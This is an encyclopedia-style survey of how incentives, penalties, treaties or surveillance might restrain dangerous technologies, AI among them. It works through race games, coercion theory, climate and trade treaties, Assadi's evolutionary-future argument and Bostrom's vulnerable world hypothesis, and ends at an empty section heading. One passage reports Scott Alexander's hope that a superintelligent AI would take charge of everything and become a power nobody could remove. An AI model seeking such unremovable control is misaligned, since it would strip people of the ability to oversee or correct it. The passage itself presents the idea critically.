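# Steering technology by incentives rather than authoritarian control

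## The trade-off between unrestrained competition and authoritarian control

Steering a technology means influencing whether people develop it, how fast, and with what precautions. A government, a group of states or an industry can steer by force or by incentives, which are rewards or penalties that change what a developer prefers to do while still letting the developer realistically refuse. The subject draws on game theory, political philosophy and the history of environmental treaties and arms control, and much of the recent writing about it concerns artificial intelligence (AI).

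The trade-off arises when rivals, whether companies or states, would each gain from a technology that endangers all of them. Restraint is a decision to delay, limit or abandon a technology that one could develop and would gain from. The party that practises it loses out, while most of the benefit goes to others. People who write about this worry about two outcomes. Competition may continue, because nobody can stop it, until it creates a danger none of the rivals wanted. Or some authority may become strong enough to stop the competition but too strong for anyone to remove.

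Reducing either unrestrained competition or authoritarian control may bring on the other, a problem philosophers saw long before modern technology. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that whoever keeps his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other party will follow, unless both fear "some coercive Power". John Locke was more afraid of such power, and thought a person was far worse off exposed to one ruler commanding a hundred thousand men than to a hundred thousand separate men. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* includes both arguments.

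Dangerous technology makes the choice harder. To stop every rival, an authority has to detect violations and punish violators by more than they gain. The easier a technology is to hide, the more the authority has to monitor private life. The extreme case is Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilization unless policing or global governance becomes far stronger. The authority could later use the same police against its critics, but if people refuse it these powers for that reason, the race continues. A race may also end in tyranny. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the belief that whoever first controls artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task) could dominate everybody else. They doubt that a winner would get so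 far ahead, but the belief is a large part of why people want to race.

Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks and writes about risks to civilization, gave a popular statement of the dilemma in *In Search of the Third Attractor*, two recorded conversations from August 2022. He named two attractors (states toward which a system tends) for a world of rapidly growing technological power. One is chaotic breakdown, and the other is the oppressive control that people build in response. The "third attractor" is whatever would avoid both. Benjamin Life's paraphrase, in the P2P Foundation Wiki's *Daniel Schmachtenberger on the Three Civilizational Attractors and the Metacrisis*, describes it as a participatory civilization that spreads capacity and wisdom instead of concentrating them, which is more an aspiration than a design. Tristan Harris (2025), in *The Narrow Path*, applied much the same scheme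 to AI, with "let it rip" leading to chaos and "lock it down" to dystopia. The futurist David Wood (2025), in *Choose coordination not chaos*, says AI governance has stalled partly because some people worry that global coordination would turn into dictatorship, while others think only dictatorship could work.

These warnings come from campaigners, and they contain little evidence that restraining competition must lead to authoritarian control, or that avoiding authoritarian control must lead to unrestrained competition. Ordinary regulation is a counterexample, because it restrains competition without authoritarian control. Drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not generally compete by cutting safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and customers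 make companies bear the cost of unsafe products. It is unclear whether anything similar can work between sovereign states, which have no common government, and for a technology where a single failure could be catastrophic.

### A game with two players

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each party believes it is better off defecting. Defecting means breaking an agreement, or refusing to join it, to gain at the others' expense. Such problems are not always bad for the public. For example, a price war is a collective action problem for sellers, but it benefits shoppers.

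Suppose two rivals, A and B, each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back, so A is tempted to cheat for a gain of 1. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back, so fear of being cheated gives A a reason to race, and racing is better by 2. A therefore does better to race whatever B does. B's position is the same, so both race and get 2 each, when both could have had 3 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to lay out the case for racing before they argue against it.

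Now let somebody impose a penalty on racing, which comes straight off the racer's payoff.

| A's payoffs | No penalty | Penalty of 1.5 | Penalty of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If B restrains: restrain or race | 3 or 4 | 3 or 2.5 | 3 or 1.5 |
| If B races: restrain or race | 0 or 2 | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or −0.5 |
| Stable outcomes | Both race | Both restrain, or both race | Both restrain |

A penalty of 1.5 outweighs the temptation but not the fear, so A no longer wants to cheat a partner who holds back but still wants to race against a partner who races. That leaves two stable outcomes, where neither party gains by changing its choice alone: both hold back, or both race. Researchers call this a trust dilemma or stag hunt.

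The parties' expectations of each other determine which of the two outcomes they reach. With a penalty of 1.5, A does better to restrain itself only if it thinks B is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. For any penalty *t* between 1 and 2, that probability must exceed 2 − *t*, so at 1.9 anything above 10 per cent is enough. Verification, by which parties check that the others are keeping an agreement, can to some extent substitute for a heavier penalty, because it makes the parties more confident in each other's restraint, while a heavier penalty reduces how confident they need to be.

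A penalty of 2.5 also outweighs the fear, so restraint is better whatever the other party does. Nobody incurs the penalty, because nobody races. A reward of 2.5 for restraint would change the choice in the same way, but somebody would have to keep providing it to both parties. This reasoning treats the payoffs as real amounts, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading anything into their numbers beyond their order, and nobody knows how large a penalty on a real race would have to be.

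The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong starting point. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligent AI is so dangerous, even for the winner, that it is a trust dilemma from the outset. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by revising the payoffs. Each side gets 1 if both race, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe, and 5 if both show restraint, because cooperation has benefits of its own. A side that races alone gets 3, because winning may not bring domination. Neither side then needs a penalty to remove the temptation to race, only assurance that the other will hold back. But this depends on both sides believing the revised payoffs, and a government that thinks the dangers are exaggerated still faces a prisoner's dilemma.

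Penalties also have limits when the stakes are very high. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, no realistic commitment between states can change the relative payoffs once they believe their survival is at stake. However, Askell and colleagues think that one-round games make cooperation look harder than it is, because real rivals usually meet again and can retaliate. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't account for companies investing in safety by degrees, misreading one another, or defecting unintentionally.

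### The range of instruments

The penalty of 1.5 could be a fine, a tariff or a missile. The table runs roughly from mild to severe.

| Instrument | How it works | Can the target refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Corrects beliefs about the danger or about what rivals are doing | Yes |
| Payments | Reward restraint with money, technology or access | Yes, and forgo the reward |
| Market access | Opens a valuable market only to those who meet a standard | Yes, and sell elsewhere |
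| Liability | Makes developers pay for the harm they cause | Yes, at the risk of a large bill |
| Trade exclusion | Closes markets to those who stay outside an agreement or break it | Depends on how much it needs the trade |
| Export controls | Withhold parts or materials that the technology requires | It keeps the wish to develop but loses some of the means |
| Bans under law | Police and courts punish development | Not lawfully |
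| Force | Seizes, sabotages or destroys the technology | No |
| Mass surveillance | Watches everybody in order to find the few who cheat | No |

The mild instruments work least well when the danger is greatest. Liability is the clearest case because it takes effect after the harm. Askell and colleagues point out that it fails when an accident is catastrophic or when the technology moves faster than the courts.

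Export controls are unusual because they do not try to change the target's preferences. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for them in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop developing AI, given "the lack of any meaningful enforcement mechanism", and proposed denying them advanced chips instead. This would give democracies a lead that they could use to build AI more carefully. He expected the lead to last only a few years, because those states would eventually make their own chips. He also warned that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could lead to an autocratic surveillance state.

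Mass surveillance changes payoffs only by making other penalties more certain. It also burdens everyone under it, including the great majority who would never build anything dangerous.

### Incentive, coercion and authoritarian control

Philosophers usually begin by distinguishing offers from threats. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that an offer is a proposal to make someone better off if they comply, and a threat is a proposal to make them worse off if they don't. Both are judged against a baseline, what would have happened without the proposal, and people often disagree about what that baseline is. "We trade only with countries that sign" is an offer to a country that never had access to the market, but a threat to one that has sold there for decades. The philosopher David Zimmerman held that even an offer can coerce if the person making it has blocked the better alternatives, which fairly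 describes some bargains between strong states and weak ones.

Alan Wertheimer's account of coercion, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard starting point, requires both a threat and that the target have no reasonable choice but to give in. The similar definition used here makes no moral judgement and counts as coercion any force, or any threat so severe that refusal is no longer a real option. Whether a threat is coercive therefore depends on the target as much as on what is threatened. For example, exclusion from a trading bloc may annoy a large economy but ruin a small one that imports its food.

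The game does not determine where this line falls, because that depends on how bad things get for the party that refuses. A penalty of 2.5 makes restraint the better choice in every case, but a parking fine does the same for most drivers, who can still pay it and park. Some writers use the word more loosely. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, says that trade restrictions against free riders exist "to coerce", though many of the measures he has in mind would count as heavy incentives here.

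Coercive power becomes authoritarian control when it is pervasive, unaccountable to the people under it and hard to remove. Coercion alone is not authoritarian. On one family of views that Kiener describes, a police officer who orders a gunman to drop his weapon or be shot is coercing him, and doing so properly. A ban on a dangerous product is also coercive, but it has none of the three features of authoritarian control if the police who enforce it answer to courts and voters can replace the legislators who passed it. The danger is that coercive power can acquire these features gradually, as when an emergency inspectorate gains wider powers, then becomes secret, and then becomes permanent.

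### Joining and complying

Courts can enforce a bargain within a country, but no higher authority can enforce one between countries. An international agreement therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party must prefer to join it and, having joined, prefer to keep it. An agreement can meet the second condition without meeting the first. A treaty that fined its members 2.5 for racing would solve the game above if every state joined, but a state that intended to race could decline to sign.

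Barrett uses the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, as an example of failure on both participation and compliance. The United States stayed out. Canada joined and was required to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but in 2005 its emissions were about 30 per cent above that target. Barrett adds that a treaty must also require substantial cuts, because one that demands nothing can easily achieve full participation and compliance. The earlier Framework Convention on Climate Change had almost every country as a member and perfect compliance, but it did not oblige any of them to reduce emissions.

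His example of success is a dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and WTO panels ruled that they broke the organization's rules. This allowed the European Union to retaliate, so it drew up tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as citrus fruit from Florida, a contested state in the coming presidential election. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin. As in the game, the threat worked without anyone carrying it out. The United States did not consider leaving the WTO, because membership was too valuable. But much less is at stake in a steel tariff than in a technology that might decide which state dominates the others. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect that an agreement on advanced AI would need very strong enforcement, and they find few concrete proposals beyond severe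 economic sanctions.

The number of parties also matters. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation, but for some problems even three is too many, while for others 200 is small enough. Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, raise the possibility that heavy outside sanctions weaken the parties' own willingness to enforce a bargain, though the evidence they start from concerns private contracts. Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that police their own shared resources suggest the same.

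Whether incentives can restrain a dangerous technology under these conditions is partly a question of fact, and the evidence is of very different kinds. Philosophical argument can establish what follows from a set of premises, such as that some technology will let a few people destroy a city, but not how likely the premises are. Mathematical models show which assumptions lead to a race and how large a penalty would end it, but the modeller chooses the payoffs. In experiments, people and AI models make actual choices, usually for low stakes and under rules that they know. Only history has cases where states gave up something they valued, including the ozone treaty and the bargains over nuclear weapons. But these cases are few, and they differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which incentive led states to act. The conduct of AI companies and governments is the most direct evidence about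 AI itself, but it covers only a few years, and a public promise of restraint is easy to keep until a rival pulls ahead.

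## Arguments that competition, not choice, decides the long-run future

In the two-player game, both rivals race and get an outcome neither wanted. Some writers have asked what would happen if rivals kept racing for centuries, with every new technology, and nobody could stop it. Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls the result an evolutionary future, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. He compares it with the future the dominant actors would have picked if they could have decided beforehand. A compromise that leaves everyone a little dissatisfied still counts as chosen, and so does a market or an election that somebody set up for a purpose. The term doesn't imply that the result is good or bad, and Assadi treats human extinction separately.

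Assadi's historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from a piece of land than hunter-gatherers, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, until nearly everyone farmed. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they displaced. Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

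The example of farming shows how competition could spread a way of life that made people sicker, but it is weaker evidence that they would have refused it. Assadi offers this account of farming's spread as a plausible reading of the evidence, and we cannot ask the hunter-gatherers what they would have chosen. The answer also depends on who is asked, since people today, who owe cities and medicine to farming, would presumably vote to keep it.

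### Two ways competition could settle the future

In the first of Assadi's two mechanisms, competition reaches a stable state. Agricultural societies dominated until industry changed which practices were advantageous, and new inventions have kept changing this since. If invention eventually runs out, the practices that are most competitive at that point could last indefinitely, however much people dislike them.

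*Meditations on Moloch* (2014), by the blogger Scott Alexander, is a popular account of how people get stuck like this. "Moloch", a name from an Allen Ginsberg poem, stands for a system that everyone hates but keeps going. In one of his examples, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so together they wipe out their profits. A filter costs $300 a month, and if every farm runs one, each earns $700. If one farmer then switches his filter off, he earns $999 while the others earn $699, and they have the same reason to follow him. Once more than 300 have done so, even the polluters earn less than $700. A pact to use filters runs into the participation problem, because each farmer earns the most if everyone else signs and he doesn't.

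*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply to the essay, objects that Alexander seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and suggests that 95 per cent selfishness might be enough to change the outcome. If this means that a farmer counts a neighbour's lost dollar as 5 cents of his own, it would not save the lake. Switching off his filter would feel like a loss of about $51, but it would save him $300. He would leave the filter on only if he counted a neighbour's dollar as at least about 30 cents. But a few farmers willing to go to some trouble to punish polluters might make more difference than a little extra kindness in everyone.

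Assadi's second mechanism is that competition changes the competitors, so by the time anyone can stop the competition, those in charge may no longer want what their predecessors wanted. He imagines digital minds, people or workers in the form of software, that can copy and modify themselves. The versions that work hardest would multiply, and traits that didn't help them work would disappear. Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2004 essay *The Future of Human Evolution*. He feared that unguided evolution could eliminate the kinds of beings we care about while still producing complex and intelligent ones, and thought only global coordination might prevent this.

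The economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models this kind of selection mathematically in space. Colonists settle a star system, build up resources there and launch "seeds" towards other systems. Nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, so it goes to whoever arrives first. If each colony launches *N* seeds and one in *A* survives the journey, a colony at the frontier has on average *G* = *N*/*A* successors. If *G* is above 1, some colonists could give up part of their growth for speed, by leaving earlier or flying farther, and still not die out. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until the leading colonists are moving as fast as they can sustain, with *G* equal to 1, meaning that on average only one of a colony's seeds survives to found another.

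Colonists can choose to stop and enjoy a star system, but those who do fall behind. This selection doesn't require most people to be selfish. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that one or two personalities determined to win at any cost could be enough, given enough generations. His model does assume that colonists differ and pass on their differences, that technology has stopped improving, and that developing neighbouring systems together brings little gain. Hanson saw at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years.

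Whether incentives could help depends on what the competitors want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, faults Alexander for not adequately separating two problems. One is a race that leaves all the competitors worse off, as on the lake, which gives them a reason to seek an agreement to stop. The other is competition against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", which want only to expand and consume resources as fast as possible. Incentives work only on competitors that value something besides winning, so nobody could offer locusts anything in return for slowing down. Carlsmith uses locusts as an extreme example and leaves open how realistic they are, but even a milder version would be harder to sway with incentives than a fish farmer.

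### Competition between states

The political scientist Allan Dafoe applied the argument to states in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. He used the term military-economic adaptationism for the way military and economic competition limits how societies can develop and use technology. A state that turns down a useful weapon or industry risks defeat or decline. Dafoe thought the scale of analysis mattered most, since particular people and institutions can shape a technology in one place and decade even if competition decides the broad direction over centuries.

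Milner and Solstad's *Technological Change and the International System* provides some evidence for this mechanism. It finds that states adopt new technology faster when competition between them is stronger, and attributes this to governments' fear of attack or coercion. But faster adoption doesn't show that competition makes states adopt technology their people don't want. A government that builds railways because it fears its neighbour may be giving its people what they would have asked for anyway.

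The essay *No True Scotland* collects evidence against this view from premodern societies whose technology diverged more than one would expect. It concludes that the workable paths are broader and more numerous than people assume, but acknowledges doubts about how much these cases apply to the modern era. A society with few dangerous neighbours can more safely be unusual, and fewer societies are in that position now.

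The similar-sounding "technology completion conjecture", as Sandberg presents it in *Differential Technology Development*, is that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless technological development effectively stops. Sandberg still thinks people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. The conjecture is about which technologies will exist, so one could accept it and also believe that people will control how they use what they invent.

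### Three conditions that could prevent it

Assadi thinks any of three conditions could, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that give a competitive advantage but do harm in the long run. Political units have grown from bands of hunter-gatherers to superpowers, though none has ruled the world. States might merge voluntarily, or one might conquer the rest after a burst of economic growth. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and Assadi imagines a similar acceleration taking a country from 15 per cent to 95 per cent. The government would also have to last. If it broke up after a million years, it would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth has left to support life.

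Something other than a government could also play this part. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a single agency, in a sense broad enough to include a world in which all advanced cultures have come to share the same values. Another possibility is a moral code that tells people to favour others who follow it. Such a code could enforce itself once enough people had accepted it.

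Assadi's second condition is strong multilateral coordination, where rivals restrain themselves without a common ruler, as the fishers of Alanya in Turkey did on a small scale. Rivals may fail to agree because they have different information about each other's strength, or because they cannot commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two countries agree that the first would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but the first country would then be stronger and might demand more. One remedy Assadi mentions is for each party to deposit a large sum as security against cheating.

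He is less sure that better technology will help. Some futurists expect advanced AI systems to coordinate easily by showing each other their code, but if those systems resemble today's, their workings may be as hard to read as a brain's. He also cites a 2015 programming contest on nuclear disarmament, in which contestants had to write inspection software that looked honest to expert judges but secretly accepted fake warheads. The winning program could accept an object containing very little fissile material, which suggests that better tools may help cheats as well as inspectors.

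The third condition, strong defensive advantage, removes the need for agreement because a community that can easily protect itself can ignore what its rivals do. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands, perhaps including the Andaman Islands, kept their way of life partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi also describes an idea, which he traces to the researcher Carl Shulman, that people could compete hard until they had a secure position and only then live by their own values.

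On Hanson's frontier, the race for unclaimed territory continues even though defence protects what somebody already holds. He assumes that even a moderately developed star system can repel invaders, because conquest uses more resources than it gains. But the people who hold those systems are the colonists who won the race to reach them, or those the colonists left behind. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's talk gave perhaps an 80 per cent chance that defence will mostly dominate in space, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value. The same reader acknowledged that a race to launch space probes might still favour the less cautious.

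### How likely is an evolutionary future?

Assadi turns the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

He gives no figures. With invented figures of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the product is 0.18. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to stop the competition.

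The product is a lower bound only if an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. Assadi finds it hard to see what else could prevent one, but something else might. Competition might also happen to lead to a future people would have chosen. If it had only a 50 per cent chance of going wrong without the three conditions, the lower bound would fall from 0.18 to 0.09 on the same invented figures. The calculation also assumes that humanity survives and keeps control of its AI systems. A 20 per cent chance that either assumption is false would lower the original 0.18 to 0.144.

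Assadi concludes that people can dismiss an evolutionary future only if they are very confident that at least one of three conditions will hold. They can be that confident without being nearly certain of any single condition. If someone is 80 per cent confident of each condition, even after the earlier ones have failed, the chance that all three fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1 per cent. But it is hard to stay 80 per cent confident after the earlier failures. For example, if states had failed to agree because technology made deception and surprise attack easy, there would be less reason to expect strong defences.

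### Why competition seems weak today

Modern societies do many things that seem to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and could give them more energy with less pollution. Some features of constitutions and religions also last for centuries without obviously helping anyone compete.

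He argues that this freedom depends on two conditions that may not last. The first is that people today live far above subsistence and can survive some waste. If there is a limit to the wealth that fixed resources can yield, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then bring it back down to subsistence. The second is that technology now changes too fast for competition to weed out inefficient institutions, because a practice that is a disadvantage with one generation of technology may not matter with the next. If technology stops changing, small disadvantages will have time to add up. A group that shrinks by 0.1 per cent a year relative to its rivals will hardly notice in a decade, but after a thousand years it will be about 37 per cent of its original relative size.

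A critic can answer that people in many countries have had fewer children as they became richer, so population growth isn't automatic. But groups that kept having large families would make up a growing share of the population, and digital minds could multiply much faster than families.

A better reply is that both of Assadi's reasons apply only after growth or invention has slowed, and somebody may settle the future before then. Assadi himself suggests that AI systems could preserve a set of goals indefinitely, because people could copy the systems and reset any that drifted, and that leaders who didn't age could stay in office forever. This would prevent an evolutionary future, but it's hardly reassuring, because even a permanent dictatorship could count as a future that humanity chose. Assadi requires only that "some group of humans" once decided what goals to give the AI systems.

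### Whether to try to stop it

An evolutionary future might not be bad. Hanson declines to praise or condemn the frontier he describes, and thinks its colonists could still find value, nobility and happiness in their hard lives. The present world is largely a product of evolution, and much in it is worth having. Assadi agrees, but points out that being morally good is different from helping a group compete, so it would be strange if the two always coincided. If the best possible future is many times better than a merely good one, even a small mismatch could lose most of the possible value. Dafoe called this loss "value erosion".

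The disagreement is largely about how much of what people value also helps in competition. Carlsmith thinks intelligence, consciousness and cooperation might survive even among locusts because they are useful, but he expects that unrestrained competition could still destroy much of what people care about most. Nobody knows whether consciousness helps a mind do its work, so it is unclear whether competition would preserve it.

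Assadi warns that efforts to prevent value erosion may achieve little, even if the erosion would be terrible. He measures an effort's benefit by how much it reduces the probability of erosion. In the invented example, a campaign that cut the chance of having no world government from 0.6 to 0.5 would reduce the bound from 0.18 to 0.15. Also, the more strongly one believes that competition overrides people's decisions, the less reason one has to expect that a decision to stop it will succeed.

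The effort could also make other dangers worse. Alexander hoped that a superintelligent AI would take charge of everything and protect human values, which would end the competition by creating a power that nobody could remove. Assadi warns that moving towards a world government raises the risk of a global tyranny, which might last longer than any before it because no rival could overtake it. If the two outcomes were equally bad, the campaign in the example would do more harm than good if it raised the chance of tyranny by more than 3 percentage points. Assadi therefore suggests that promoting multilateral coordination may be more promising than promoting a world government.

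## Arguments for surveillance and world government, and the replies

Assadi feared that a world government could become a tyranny that no rival could overtake, but some dangers might be bad enough to justify that risk. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that, by default, destroys the civilization that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back. Bostrom attributes humanity's not having drawn a black ball so far to luck rather than careful policy.

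Bostrom's main example begins in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had needed only a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Szilard would have wanted other physicists to stop publishing, but he couldn't have persuaded them without explaining the danger, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out.

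In the optimistic scenario, after the first few cities were destroyed, police might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes, pay informants and execute people on the spot for having banned materials. In the pessimistic scenario, factions would fight nuclear civil wars until nobody could build a bomb any more.

### The hypothesis

The vulnerable world hypothesis predicts devastation only if technological development continues and civilization stays in what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

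- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism solves collective action problems between states, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

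Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity. Bostrom chose a threshold short of extinction because he thinks even people who distrust surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent disasters on this scale. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

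### Where incentives could work

The hypothesis covers four types of vulnerability, and incentives have very different prospects against each.

| Type | Example | Who causes the devastation | What incentives could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people who want destruction | Little, except through suppliers |
| 2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful states | A lot, if somebody can still punish the attacker |
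| 2b | Worse global warming | Millions of people, each doing slight harm | A lot, if enough states impose them |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | Nobody on purpose | Little, because nobody knows of the danger |

If nuclear weapons were easy to make, penalties would not be enough to prevent their use, because some people would use them even if they were certain to die. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which would mean over 8,000 people today. He doesn't base this figure on a count, but he notes that the Aum Shinrikyo cult and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

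Persuading half of these people to change their minds wouldn't help much either. Bostrom estimates that it would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many destroyers a future weapon would require, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the number could be anywhere from one to a million, a range of six orders of magnitude, halving the pool of destroyers shrinks it by only 0.3 of an order, or 5 per cent of the range. For a range of three orders, the figure is 10 per cent.

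Incentives could still affect the companies that sell the ingredients. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored firms could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. A firm that wants to keep its licence has a reason to check its customers, even if some of them can't be deterred. This approach doesn't work when the ingredients are as common as glass.

A safe first strike is a problem of deterrence between states. In the Cold War, missile submarines made it very hard for either superpower to destroy all of the other's weapons at once, so an attacker could expect retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first might have escaped almost unharmed. In the two-player game, such a strike would remove the penalty for attacking by destroying the player who would have imposed it. Bostrom mentions a race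 to superintelligent AI as a possible case of this type, because the leader may have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to a more reckless competitor.

He expects states would probably fail to solve such a problem without effective global governance. He points out that decades of negotiation achieved only limited nuclear disarmament, although both superpowers accepted the danger was real. Surveillance of citizens wouldn't solve the problem, and might make war more likely by helping governments tax and conscript.

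In the third case, mass temptation, an action would save anyone who took it some fraction of their income but would devastate civilization if half of humanity took it. Bostrom thinks a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many people. He bases this on how little most people give to global charity, though he grants that people may sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to do good. If people became altruistic enough to resist a saving of 2 per cent instead of 1, it would help only with technologies that offered a saving between those figures.

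But a small penalty can outweigh a weak temptation. If an action saves someone 1 per cent of their income and they have an even chance of being caught, any fine above 2 per cent of their income means they lose money on average. The authorities don't have to watch everybody, because the damage builds up slowly, polluters can pay afterwards, and it doesn't matter if a few escape. However, each state would prefer the others to impose the fines. Bostrom would have a global institution compel them all, but he says little about whether trade rules or payments could persuade them, and he acknowledges that the ozone treaty succeeded.

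The last type is an unforeseen accident that even well-coordinated people would have caused. It is named after a hypothetical physics experiment that turns the Earth into an exotic form of matter. Experts do make large mistakes. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Funding more careful research might reveal such a danger in time. Surveillance and world government offer no particular protection, since a world government could make the same mistake.

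### Slowing the dangerous technologies

Bostrom thinks that stopping all technological progress is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He favours differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, he advises scientists to avoid work on laser isotope separation, which could make bomb material easier to produce, and to work instead on detecting disease outbreaks or secret weapons programmes. A defence is most useful if it arrives before the weapon. But if attack always remains easier than defence, changing the order in which they arrive only delays the danger.

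The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that this advice depends on altruism, because markets undersupply safety. He says the same of the defensive programme proposed by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. He considers one remedy, an "AI danger tax", which would charge AI companies for the harm their systems do, much as a carbon tax charges polluters, and could make safer research more profitable without forbidding anything. But a catastrophe that may never happen is much harder to price than harm already done, and Nielsen expects some dangerous projects to come from anonymous groups with hardly any money to tax.

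### The freedom tag

To stop people whom no penalty deters, police would have to catch them while they were still preparing. Bostrom illustrates this with the "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name. Everybody wears a device around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI programs check the recordings in real time for suspicious movements or objects. If they find any, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. The officers are also under constant watch.

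Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world output if the tag cost about $140 per person a year. For 8 billion people, that comes to about $1.1 trillion a year. He thinks the savings on ordinary crime might more than pay for it. But $140 is a price he thinks the technology may soon reach, and it doesn't include what people would lose by living under the system.

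False alarms would be a serious problem because plotters are so rare. Bostrom imagines that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million is a plotter and the system catches them all, keeping to that ratio would mean wrongly jailing at most one innocent person in 10,000. At that rate, about 800,000 innocent people worldwide would be in prison.

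Bostrom argues that governments shouldn't wait for a black ball to appear before building such a system, because it would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days ahead. They could build it early and leave it mostly switched off, but he admits that such "turnkey totalitarianism" is a risk even if nobody intends to use it that way. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before the system can operate, as one safeguard. The tag is pervasive by design, so whether it becomes authoritarian control depends on whether its wearers can hold its operators to account and get rid of it.

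Surveillance would also have to be worldwide. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that declined to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone, even if it declined because its constitution protected privacy. Bostrom therefore adds a global authority that can compel states to cooperate. It could be an international institution, or a superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency.

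He does not recommend any of this. He argues that the hypothesis gives a reason for stronger policing and global governance, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He leaves most of the arguments against these measures to others, and does not say whether they outweigh the arguments in favor. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories. His argument also does not imply that banning AI would need a global police state, because universal monitoring is meant for weapons that individuals can make from common materials.

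### Could faster progress make people safer?

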